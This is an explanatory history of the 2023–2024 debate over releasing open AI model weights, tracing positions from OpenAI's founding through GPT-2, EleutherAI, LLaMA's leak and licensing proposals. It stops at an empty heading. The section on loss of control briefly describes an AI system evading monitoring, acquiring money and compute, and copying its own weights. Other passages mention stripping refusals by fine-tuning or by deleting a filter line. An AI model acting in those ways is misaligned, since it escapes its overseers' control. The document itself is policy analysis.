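# The Split Between Open-Science Advocates and Catastrophic-Risk Groups over Open Model Weights, 2023–2024

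## What open weights are and who disagreed about them

In 2023 and 2024, researchers, companies and campaigners argued over whether developers of powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models should let anyone download them. Many people on both sides feared that a few companies would come to control advanced AI, and with it great wealth and political influence. Open-science advocates, including Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing models, argued that free release spreads that power and lets outsiders check how models behave. Catastrophic-risk groups, such as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, argued that free release makes dangerous capabilities public and that nobody can then recall them. Governments were drafting their first rules for such models at the same time.

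### Weights, and what a download allows

A language model contains a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, text is run through the model and the weights are repeatedly adjusted to improve its predictions. Sexton (2024), in *What is “Open” AI?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, gives the example of a trained model that receives the words "lions and tigers and bears" and predicts "oh my".

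The weights are the expensive part of a model. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, the main academic case for caution, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) put the computing cost of training a leading model at $10 million to $100 million. The resulting file is usually smaller than 256 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. To run it, a user also needs inference code, which a competent programmer can write quickly, and enough computing power, which is still an obstacle for the largest models.

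Someone who uses ChatGPT or Claude has no access to the weights, because the model runs on the company's servers. The company can therefore watch for abuse, limit how much each customer uses, close accounts, fix a safeguard for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer loses all of these controls over any copy that someone downloads.

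A case from January 2024 shows the difference. Two entrepreneurs had used ChatGPT to build Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, forbids political campaigning with its models and shut the bot down. If the pair had built it on Llama 2, which Meta offers for download, Meta could have suppressed the bot on Facebook and Instagram but, as Sexton points out, could not have switched it off.

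Much of what people do with open weights is useful. A hospital can run a model on its own machines and keep patient records in the building. A small team can fine-tune a model (train it further on its own examples) for a language the original developer neglected. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. They can also repeat an old experiment on the same weights, which is often impossible with hosted models because companies retire them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) describe these benefits at length in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, and Seger and colleagues accept most of them.

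The same access lets a user remove safeguards. With the image generator Stable Diffusion, deleting a single line of inference code removed the safety filter. Refusals trained into the weights take more work to remove, but fine-tuning can undo them too. By 2026, a search of Hugging Face for "abliterated" models, whose refusals someone has removed, returned more than 8,000 results, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Giving a model a new dangerous skill is harder because it takes a suitable dataset, computing power and expertise. Some companies also let customers fine-tune hosted models through a controlled interface. Kapoor and colleagues note that customers can weaken safeguards this way too, although the company can inspect the training data they submit.

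### Why a release cannot be undone

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the publisher cannot delete their copies. Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub can take a model down, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, this is a significant barrier to casual misusers. But takedowns do little to stop a determined person, who can find the file on another site or get it from someone who saved it. A developer who discovers a flaw can publish a corrected version, but people who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old one.

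Both sides agreed that open release is permanent. Seger and colleagues wrote that it has no "undo" function, and Kapoor and colleagues, who were far more favourable to openness, called it irreversible. The two sides disagreed about what follows from this. Permanence is a reason to wait if a model might prove dangerous after release. But it does little harm if the model adds little to what criminals can already do, and it protects users from a company that might otherwise withdraw a tool they depend on.

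### From hosted models to full open source

A company can keep a model entirely to itself, release enough for anybody to rebuild it, or choose one of several options in between. The grades below combine the scales in Seger and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Grade of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; only the developer runs the model | Chinchilla (DeepMind) |
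| Hosted application | Use the model through the developer's own app or website | Midjourney |
| Structured access | Use, and sometimes fine-tune or study, the model through a controlled interface | GPT-4 (OpenAI) |
| Gated download | Obtain the weights with the developer's approval | The first LLaMA (Meta), before its weights leaked |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | Llama 2 (Meta) |
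| Full open source | Download the weights, code and training data, and study or rebuild the system | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

Structured access ranges from an ordinary paid interface to special arrangements for auditors and academics. Seger and colleagues proposed the more generous versions as a substitute for releasing the most capable models. But the developer decides who gets access and what they may examine, which limits outside critics.

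People also disagreed about what counts as an "open source" model. In ordinary software, the label dates from 1998 and requires a licence that meets ten criteria, including that it not discriminate between users or purposes. Meta called Llama 2 open source, but its licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbade using the model's output to train rival language models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the criteria, objected. Even a licence that met all ten criteria would not settle whether a model is open source, because a model has no obvious equivalent of source code. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, a paper that came out of a Mozilla-backed meeting at Columbia University, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) asked whether the training data or the weights should count as the source.

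The definition of "open source" affected the argument. Seger and colleagues used the term for any model whose architecture and weights are public because, they argued, a malicious user would ignore the licence anyway. The harms they feared require only the weights, but several of the scientific benefits also require the training data, which most developers who publish weights withhold. Researchers need that data to trace a bias to its origin or to find out whether a model saw the test questions in training. Advocates who credited open weights with all the benefits of full open source were therefore claiming too much.

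### Who stood on each side

The list of signatories to Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published in autumn 2023, gives a fair picture of the openness side. Its 1,821 names included Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, Arthur Mensch of the French start-up Mistral, Stella Biderman of the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, an investor from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the French minister for digital affairs. Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute also signed, though their organisations more often criticise large technology companies than side with them. The signatories described their perspectives as "sometimes divergent", including on how developers should release open models.

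Civil-rights and digital-rights groups had their own reasons for supporting openness. Twenty-three organisations and twenty-four academics signed *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), a letter to the US Secretary of Commerce. The signatories included the National Fair Housing Alliance and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They argued, among other things, that regulators and civil society can more easily check an open model for compliance with civil-rights law. They acknowledged that openness may sometimes make risks worse, and asked officials to judge open models by their marginal risk, the harm that release adds to what closed models and existing tools already make possible.

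On the risk side, academics mostly took a conditional position. Seger and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford and several universities, thought that open release had so far done more good than harm, and that existing models had arguably not reached the threshold for the most extreme risks. But they claimed that some models in the near future would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. Campaigners were blunter, and in September 2023 activists called a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office against what they called "irreversible proliferation". They described the company's existing models as fundamentally unsafe, though at least one sympathiser thought that description was wrong.

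The laboratories that sell access to closed models made up the rest of the risk side. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023, alongside academics such as Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The companies' position was awkward because they stood to gain from any rule that hampered free competitors. Critics therefore accused them of regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the firms it should restrain. The companies also differed in how they treated open weights. Google released a downloadable model, Gemma, in February 2024 while keeping its flagship Gemini closed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed an industry letter defending open weights in July 2026 and that Anthropic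 declined to; Amodei wrote that his company had never sought a ban.

Some people belonged to both groups. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, signed the extinction statement and the Mozilla one. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, signed the extinction statement and the letter to the Commerce Secretary, and was an author of the paper by Kapoor and colleagues. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed all three documents. Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI had publicly released Stable Diffusion, signed the extinction statement. These positions were compatible, because the extinction statement is one sentence long and does not mention open weights. Taking extinction seriously therefore did not settle a person's view on release. Biderman and Peter Cihon of GitHub also commented on the paper by Seger and colleagues and then helped write the one by Kapoor and colleagues.

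CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the picture of two opposed camps an oversimplification. People with the same priority could disagree. Among those who cared most about safety, some wanted closed models so that the developer could stop abuse, while others wanted open ones so that more people could find the flaws. A person might also welcome the release of every model that existed in 2024 but oppose the release of a much stronger future model.

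### Three dangers under one word

Part of the confusion came from the word "risk", which covered three dangers that open release affects in different ways.

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model's abilities to cause harm. Examples range from scams and fake intimate images to cyberattacks and, at the extreme, help for non-experts with biological weapons. Open weights give every user a version of the model without working safeguards. How much this matters depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from access. Publishing ordinary software has tended to favour defenders, who find and fix security flaws. Seger and colleagues expected releasing highly capable models to favour attackers, because the models' flaws are slow to research and hard to repair, while the signatories of Mozilla's statement held that public access and scrutiny make technology safer.

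Loss of control, in which an AI system escapes its operators' direction, can happen without a malicious user. The system might evade monitoring, acquire money and computing power, or copy its own weights to another machine. Seger and colleagues regarded such abilities as more speculative than misuse. Keeping weights secret does not remove the danger, because it could arise inside a company that never publishes anything. Nobody can shut down all the copies of a published model, but publication also gives independent researchers models on which to study the problem. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors granted in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that publishing weights can advance safety research, but still thought it irresponsible to publish a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction.

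Open weights might reduce the concentration of power over AI. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it will do for everyone who relies on it, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can change what it does. Seger and colleagues counted this among the real benefits of release. Open-science advocates admitted that the benefit has limits. Basdevant and colleagues, including LeCun and Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, observed that adapting large models requires expensive chips, so openness does not necessarily reduce the power of well-resourced laboratories. Only a few firms can afford to train a large model, and anyone who builds on a published one depends on those firms' willingness to publish the next.

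Prominent speakers shifted between different dangers. In a passage that CSET reproduces, LeCun weighed the power of proprietary systems over "everyone's digital diet" against catastrophes from the misuse of open models. He thus compared concentration with misuse and left out loss of control. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in remarks quoted by Sexton that open-sourcing a sufficiently potent AI would be foolish, an argument that applies equally well to misuse and loss of control. Withholding weights may reduce misuse while increasing concentration. Two people who feared all three dangers could therefore support opposite policies, either because they ranked the dangers differently or because they ranked them alike but disagreed about how likely each was. Political scientists can tell such cases apart with the advocacy coalition framework, which sorts each side's beliefs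 by how hard they are to change.

Did the open-science advocates and the catastrophic-risk groups have different goals, or did they share the same goals but disagree about the facts and about which rules would serve those goals?

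## Before 2023: openness as a defence against concentrated power

Before they split, the two sides shared a worry that AI would concentrate power. Around 2015, many people who expected human-level AI feared that one organisation, most likely Google, would build it first and gain power over everyone else. OpenAI's founders presented openness as a protection against this. Others who took advanced AI just as seriously thought openness would make it more dangerous.

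Openness in 2015 mostly meant publishing research papers and source code, and the arguments were not yet about weights. Some of them assumed that a good design would matter more than the computing power needed to run it.

### OpenAI's founding promise

OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced its founding statement the same day on the Future of Life Institute's website. The founders wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". They said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world.

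The promise was therefore conditional. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording a day later, but the copy of the announcement now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely".

Altman told the journalist Steven Levy, in an interview that the blogger Scott Alexander quoted in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." Levy asked whether this would also help a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and that many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than the rest. He was claiming both that wide access prevents a monopoly and that many AIs of similar strength restrain one another.

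The founders expressed the same fear in private messages. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these messages, many of which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that, if someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In a message a month later, he described a "distributed version of the future" as the safest one, but expected a continuing discussion about which work to open-source and which to withhold. In November he proposed requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. The founders had thus considered limits on openness before they announced the laboratory.

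### Alexander's objection and the founders' reply

Alexander published his essay six days after the launch. He asked readers to imagine a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI for as long as it takes to make it safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because skipping the tests saves time. Dr. Good's best hope is that the most capable researchers join the careful team and give it a lead. But if that team publishes its work as it goes, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch the system on while Dr. Good is still testing.

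The argument assumes that a "hard takeoff" is likely, meaning that AI goes from modest to superhuman ability too fast for anyone to react. It also assumes that superhuman systems are hard to control, so an untested one might pursue goals nobody intended. Alexander conceded that OpenAI's plan made sense if progress was slow and control was easy. The main question would then be who owned the AIs, and spreading them widely would help.

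He also thought the founders overrated the danger of monopoly. Microsoft had once seemed unassailable, but competitors had overtaken it, and governments could break up a company that grew too strong. Even if Google took over the world, he wrote, that would not be comparable to the probable destruction of the human race. Altman and Alexander therefore disagreed about both the pace of technical progress and how bad concentrated power would be compared with an AI that nobody controlled.

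The founders read the essay. On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court documents sent Musk a link to it and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Within the hour, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered that it would "make sense to start being less open" as the technology advanced. He explained that the laboratory's name meant everyone should share in the benefits of AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right recruitment strategy for the time being, and Musk replied "Yup".

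OpenAI (2024) published this exchange to defend itself against Musk's claim that it had betrayed its mission, so the company had an interest in choosing it. Still, the email is good evidence of what its leaders thought three weeks after the launch, years before they had a product to protect, and it shows that they published research partly to attract staff. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, was fairly candid about the plan two months later, when a *Wired* fact-checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He drafted a reply saying that this was the best approach in the short term, but that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

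Hibbard (2016) disputed Alexander's picture in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted overwhelming public opposition to secret, large-scale AI projects, and answered Alexander's essay in part by pointing to the large computing resources the first human-level AI would require. Alexander later conceded much of this, explaining in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that he had once expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, which would have let anyone who had them run a leading laboratory.

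### Bostrom on the short run and the long run

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, wrote *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* in 2016, when he knew of no earlier academic work on the subject. The journal *Global Policy* published the article in February 2017. Bostrom used "openness" to mean the prompt release of source code and the free publication of algorithms and scientific ideas.

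Bostrom thought openness would be beneficial in the short run, because sharing existing code and ideas lets many more people use them at almost no extra cost. Over a somewhat longer period, openness might weaken the incentive to invest, because a company earns less from an idea that its rivals can copy. He therefore thought the effect of forcing everyone to be open was unclear, but that a single laboratory choosing to be more open would probably speed up progress. He expected faster progress to do more good than harm for some time.

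He asked how openness would affect two problems in the long run. The control problem is how to design an advanced AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that whoever commands such an AI uses it for the common good.

Openness matters to both mainly because it makes the race closer. If every laboratory has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, and more of them reach the front together. If making a finished system safe takes another six months, a laboratory with a long lead can accept the delay, but a less careful competitor would overtake one that is only a few weeks ahead. The same is true if a safe system runs a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one. With enough competitors, at least one will probably go ahead without the safeguards. Alexander makes the same argument but assumes that one particular rival is reckless.

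A close race helps with the political problem because no single developer is likely to take all the benefits. Bostrom acknowledged that this was Musk's reason for founding OpenAI, but added that who gains depends on what is scarce. If everyone has the algorithms but computing power is scarce, influence goes to those who can pay for computers, which roughly preserves the existing distribution of wealth and power. Openness helps small teams if ideas are the scarce resource.

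He illustrated the second case with a model in which building an AI takes *k* key ideas and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. Someone working alone for *y* years finds a particular idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. For a group of *n* researchers who share their findings only with each other, the probability for each idea is *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*). The group is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed as the individual. If *p* is 10 per cent and the group has ten members, *q* is about 65 per cent, and the group is about 6.5 times as likely to succeed when the AI needs one idea and about 276 times as likely when it needs three. Secrecy thus favours large organisations. If everybody publishes, a small team has to supply only the last idea, and its chance of winning is roughly proportional to its size. An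 outsider might then gain control of the future, although OpenAI's founders wanted that control to be broadly distributed.

Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would restrain one another. Laboratories that share code may build systems with the same flaw, so that all of them fail in the same way. And if some future technology favours attackers, such as a cheap engineered microbe with no affordable defence, each additional group that can produce it makes a disaster more likely. Catastrophic-risk groups made much the same argument about open weights in 2023.

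On the other hand, he thought that outsiders could improve safety work. Developers can deceive themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its performance, and independent researchers might correct them. A firm commitment to share the benefits could also reduce the pressure to race, since the losers would still gain. Openness about safety techniques seemed to him almost entirely good.

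Bostrom considered the strategy of publishing while AI was weak and stopping when it became dangerous, which Sutskever had described in his still-private email. This would secure the early benefits and avoid most of the later risk. But as Bostrom put it, reversible openness cannot serve as "a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI". OpenAI therefore could not keep the option to stop sharing and also guarantee against a monopoly.

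Bostrom's conclusions were tentative and depended partly on values, so two people could accept all his predictions and still disagree about publishing. Someone who cares chiefly about people alive today has strong reason to favour openness, because it speeds progress and spreads the benefits more widely. But the risk of extinction dominates if future generations are given equal weight, and on that basis Bostrom judged the political effects of a closer race to be negative overall.

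His readers in the safety community disagreed. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, reported a dispute both inside and outside the AI safety field, and called the fear of concentrated power justified. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a critic complained that OpenAI was creating more competitors for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and that some of them might care less about safety.

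### From distributing AI to distributing its benefits

OpenAI's leaders still feared a monopoly, but they relied less and less on publication to prevent one. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it had a "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. By September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had the same fear about Musk, who was negotiating for control of a planned for-profit company. They wrote to him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", but that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, was their term for a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The negotiations concerned board seats and voting rights, and nobody suggested publishing the technology to make control of the company matter less.

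Some of the founders' circle had also begun to think that openness helped the strongest competitors. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article on China's plans for AI, predicted that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and called this perhaps "another reason to change course". In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, warned that a poorly funded laboratory publishing its research might be helping Google "for free", since Google could copy any advance and run it on far more computers. This reversed the original argument for openness, because if computing power decides who wins, publishing ideas can increase the concentration of power.

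OpenAI also changed how it described its aims. In 2015 its founders wanted to distribute AI. On an early mission page, from when the laboratory had about 60 staff, OpenAI instead promised to spread the *benefits* of AGI as widely and evenly as possible, which a company can do while keeping the technology to itself.

The Charter of April 2018 made this position official. OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It also said that it currently published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future, while it shared more of its work on safety, policy and standards. Publishing less is compatible with the promise about power only if the public trusts OpenAI to use its control well. The Charter contained no test for when a model was too dangerous to publish and gave nobody outside OpenAI a say in the decision.

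### GPT-2: the first dispute about withholding weights

OpenAI acted on that clause in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. Citing the Charter, it withheld the full model because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or impersonations in bulk. It published a research paper and a version less than a tenth of the size. Larger versions followed in May and August, and in November it released the full model, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

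The argument was now about weights. Other researchers could read how GPT-2 worked, but to use a full-size version they had to pay to train their own. Many academics objected. Anima Anandkumar, a computer scientist at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear while obstructing reproducible science. Defenders of the decision replied that researchers should practise restraint on a fairly harmless model before a dangerous one arrived.

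Two young researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of GPT-2 in August 2019, using about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI had therefore delayed public access to such a model by only about six months. The absence of serious misuse suggests the fears were exaggerated, although would-be abusers could not download a model of that size during those six months.

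Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also trained a copy of GPT-2 and announced in June 2019 that he would release it. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere in the safety community. He still did not think GPT-2 was especially dangerous, but he did not want to undermine one of the first attempts by a laboratory to establish a norm of caution.

### EleutherAI's case for release

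A year later Leahy took the opposite course. OpenAI had built GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and offered access only through a controlled interface. In July 2020 Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started a Discord group to build an open equivalent. The group became EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that relied on donated computing power. It released GPT-Neo in March 2021 and GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, that June.

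Leahy argued for releasing large language models in a June 2021 essay on EleutherAI's blog, "Why Release a Large Language Model?". His main reason was that future systems of the same kind might become powerful enough to escape human control, and safety researchers needed to study large models from the inside before that happened. Some behaviour appears only in larger models, and a paid interface would not let researchers look inside them. Without public weights, only the staff of rich laboratories could do much of this research.

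He also argued that withholding the weights would prevent little harm, because OpenAI's published results had already shown that a model like GPT-3 was possible, and any government or large company could build one. Secrecy would mostly exclude academics and independent researchers. This was an early version of the marginal-risk argument, and it was fairly strong for GPT-J, which was much smaller than GPT-3. It would not justify releasing a model more capable than any that governments or companies already had.

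The prediction about research proved at least partly right. Scientists used GPT-2 and GPT-J to study where language models store facts and how to edit them, which requires access to the weights. That does not show that release made the world safer on balance. As Bostrom argued in 2016, outsiders who gain access can work on performance as well as safety, and openness helps with control only if it speeds up safety work more than performance work.

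### Leahy's turn towards restriction

In 2022 Leahy, Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, a London company that works on keeping advanced AI under human control. By 2023 Leahy was a prominent campaigner against the race to superhuman AI and was calling on governments to limit the computing power that anyone could use to train a model. EleutherAI continued to publish models under Stella Biderman.

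His concern about safety was not new in 2023. He was already worried about losing control of AI when he held back his copy of GPT-2 out of respect for a norm of caution, and when he defended GPT-J as a tool for safety research. He seems to have changed his estimate of how soon dangerous systems would arrive and whether research on public models could keep up. A limit on training would also apply to closed laboratories, so he had not simply adopted OpenAI's position.

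### A shared worry, but not an alliance

Personal and institutional ties crossed what later became the dividing line. The Future of Life Institute published OpenAI's announcement and then Alexander's essay against it. Yoshua Bengio, who warned the US Senate in 2023 about the release of powerful models, was one of OpenAI's first advisers. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, sat on OpenAI's board. EleutherAI's founders argued for release in terms of AI safety.

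These people never had the common demand that an alliance would have needed, and their disagreements were already visible in 2016. OpenAI's founders wanted to spread AI's benefits while deciding for themselves what to publish. EleutherAI did not want a company to make that decision for everyone else. Alexander thought the danger of monopoly was too small to justify the risk of openness, and Bostrom thought the case for openness depended on its kind, its timing and the weight one gave to future generations.

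The disagreements had few consequences because they were about what a laboratory should choose to do. Without needing the other side's consent, developers could train a rival model if they disliked OpenAI's caution, as Gokaslan and Cohen did, or hold a model back if they admired it, as Leahy had. A law requiring permission to release weights would take that choice away, and people who feared both monopoly and catastrophe would have to decide which risk they would rather accept.

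## February to September 2023: leaked weights, licensing proposals and the first public break

In early 2023 developers could still decide whether to publish a model's weights. Meta chose a compromise for LLaMA, a language model it announced on 24 February, by letting researchers apply for the weights and reviewing applications case by case. A week later the weights were online for anyone to copy. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, an unknown person with approved access had posted them.

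Gradual release of this kind, in which academics and officials receive a model before anonymous internet users, was a popular idea at the time. The leak showed that a single recipient could make the model fully public. Observers might conclude either that developers should keep weights on their own servers, or that weights will escape whatever the rules are, so that restrictions mainly burden the people who obey them.

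### The pause letter and LAION's petition

The most prominent demand that spring concerned the training of models, not their release. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Yoshua Bengio signed the letter, which eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

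The signatories objected to concentrated power as well as to dangerous technology. They asked whether society should automate away all jobs or risk losing control of civilisation, and wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". They wanted public authority over the companies, through new regulators, mandatory audits, liability for harm, and official tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power.

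A pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have mainly affected companies that kept their best models closed, since no model with published weights was as capable as GPT-4. But the signatories also wanted technical means of tracing leaked models, and the Future of Life Institute's April brief, *Policymaking In The Pause*, included measures to prevent leaks. Leaks would have made the oversight they proposed harder, because a regulator can supervise a company's servers far more easily than copies of a model on thousands of private machines.

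LAION, a German non-profit that publishes datasets and models for AI research, answered on 29 March with *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research*. Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made much the same complaint about power. They wrote that universities, government agencies and whole nations were coming to depend on a few large corporations that operated with little transparency or public accountability. They called the idea of slowing down understandable but untenable, because companies and states would continue the work in secret and public researchers would lose the ability to check it.

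The petitioners proposed a publicly funded international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. It would have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips and answer to democratically elected institutions in the participating countries. Its staff would build GPT-4-class models and publish them with their training data. Public money would also pay for training, a cost that publishing weights does not reduce.

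The petition also accepted some restrictions on access. High-risk work would take place in safety laboratories with defined security levels, like those for research on dangerous microbes, although the results would be public. LAION's co-founder Christoph Schuhmann told the technology news site Sifted that a board of professors, open-source researchers and people from medium-sized businesses should ration the chips, and that politicians and scientists should elect the board. LAION thus accepted that someone must control access to the scarcest resource, but wanted that control to be public. The petition attracted much less support than the call for a pause, and openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) records 3,627 signatures.

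A month later, LAION and others wrote to the European Parliament about the draft AI Act, which was about to impose requirements on foundation models (general-purpose models that others can adapt to many tasks). LAION's *Open Letter to EU Parliament* supported AI oversight but warned that overbroad rules could stifle open research and harm safety, competition and European sovereignty. At this stage, the open-science advocates objected to particular rules, not to regulation as such.

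### From the extinction statement to the senators' letter

Licensing became part of the debate in May, when Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed it to a Senate committee. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, objected that licences could further concentrate the industry and harm innovation, according to an August 2023 article in TIME.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement does not mention concentrated power or any remedy. The Center's accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had signed but that leaders from Meta had not.

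Meta's leaders disagreed that AI posed an extreme risk. Mark Zuckerberg said he did not understand the doomsday scenarios and called the people who promoted them "pretty irresponsible". Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, called fears of extreme risk "preposterously stupid". For them the dispute was largely about facts, and people who thought extinction was a fantasy would not give up much openness to prevent it. LAION's position was different, since its petition had proposed high-security laboratories for dangerous research.

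In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the Judiciary subcommittee on technology, wrote to Zuckerberg about LLaMA. They complained that Meta seemed not to have considered the ethical implications of a public release, and asked how the leak had happened and whether the company would release models differently in future.

### What *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed

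In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) developed the idea of licensing in detail. Its 24 authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks, and not all of them endorsed every claim. They defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. They did not think existing models had such abilities, but thought it prudent to assume the next generation might. One way to identify possible frontier models was by the amount of computation used in training, and they mentioned a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, perhaps more than anyone had yet used.

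They gave three reasons why ordinary rules for particular uses, such as medicine or policing, would miss some of the danger:

- **Unexpected capabilities.** A model may acquire abilities that its developer neither planned nor detected, and users may find more after release.
- **Deployment safety.** Nobody knows how to make a model refuse harmful requests reliably, and users keep finding ways around the safeguards.
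- **Proliferation.** Running a model costs far less than training it, so many more people could misuse a leading model than could build one.

Their examples of proliferation included LLaMA and Alpaca. Stanford researchers built Alpaca for less than $600 by fine-tuning LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. The researchers soon took Alpaca offline because of its cost and safety problems, but left the instructions for rebuilding it on GitHub. Later research suggested that this method does not match the larger model's abilities, which makes Alpaca a weaker example of proliferation.

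The three problems are worse together. If a company publishes a model and users then discover a dangerous ability, criminals and hostile governments will have the model too, and no regulator can reach them. Anderljung and colleagues called open release a potentially important public good because it lowers costs and helps academics hold developers to account. For frontier models, however, they compared it to publishing a software flaw. Security researchers often keep a flaw secret until the manufacturer fixes it, and developers might likewise hold back dangerous capabilities until they could show that release was safe.

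How much a developer could release would depend on a risk assessment. A chatbot that answers school biology questions would face no extra restrictions. If the assessment left serious doubt, the developer might withhold the weights from high-risk parties and monitor the model for perhaps a year. A model that could help with vaccines but also with vaccine-resistant pathogens would need strict safeguards, such as identity checks on users and limits on fine-tuning. The developer should not deploy a model that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture, and should consider deleting it. Assessors would count an ability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increased the risk compared with what people could already do without it. Open-science advocates later asked officials to apply this marginal-risk test.

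To enforce such standards, governments could rely on voluntary certification, let a regulator impose fines, or require a licence. A licence to deploy a model would resemble the approval of a new drug. Anderljung and colleagues thought a licence to develop one might also be necessary, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally while still testing them. But they considered licensing justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches seemed inadequate. They thought it might be excessive for the systems of 2023.

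They also recognised that regulation can strengthen established companies, and wrote that the people designing it should actively combat this. They suggested subsidies for smaller developers, independent expertise, and waiting periods before officials could move into the industry. They treated concentration of power as a side effect that good design could limit. None of these measures would give outsiders the weights of a restricted model.

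Companies worried about extreme risks did not all support licensing, even though critics said it would protect those with closed models. Markus Anderljung wrote on an internet forum that a licensing regime was probably necessary, and that the paper was less definite so that it could represent all its authors. A source at Anthropic told TIME that the company had not signed on as an author because it thought it was too early to discuss licensing. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had called licensing "bad policy".

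### Howard's reply

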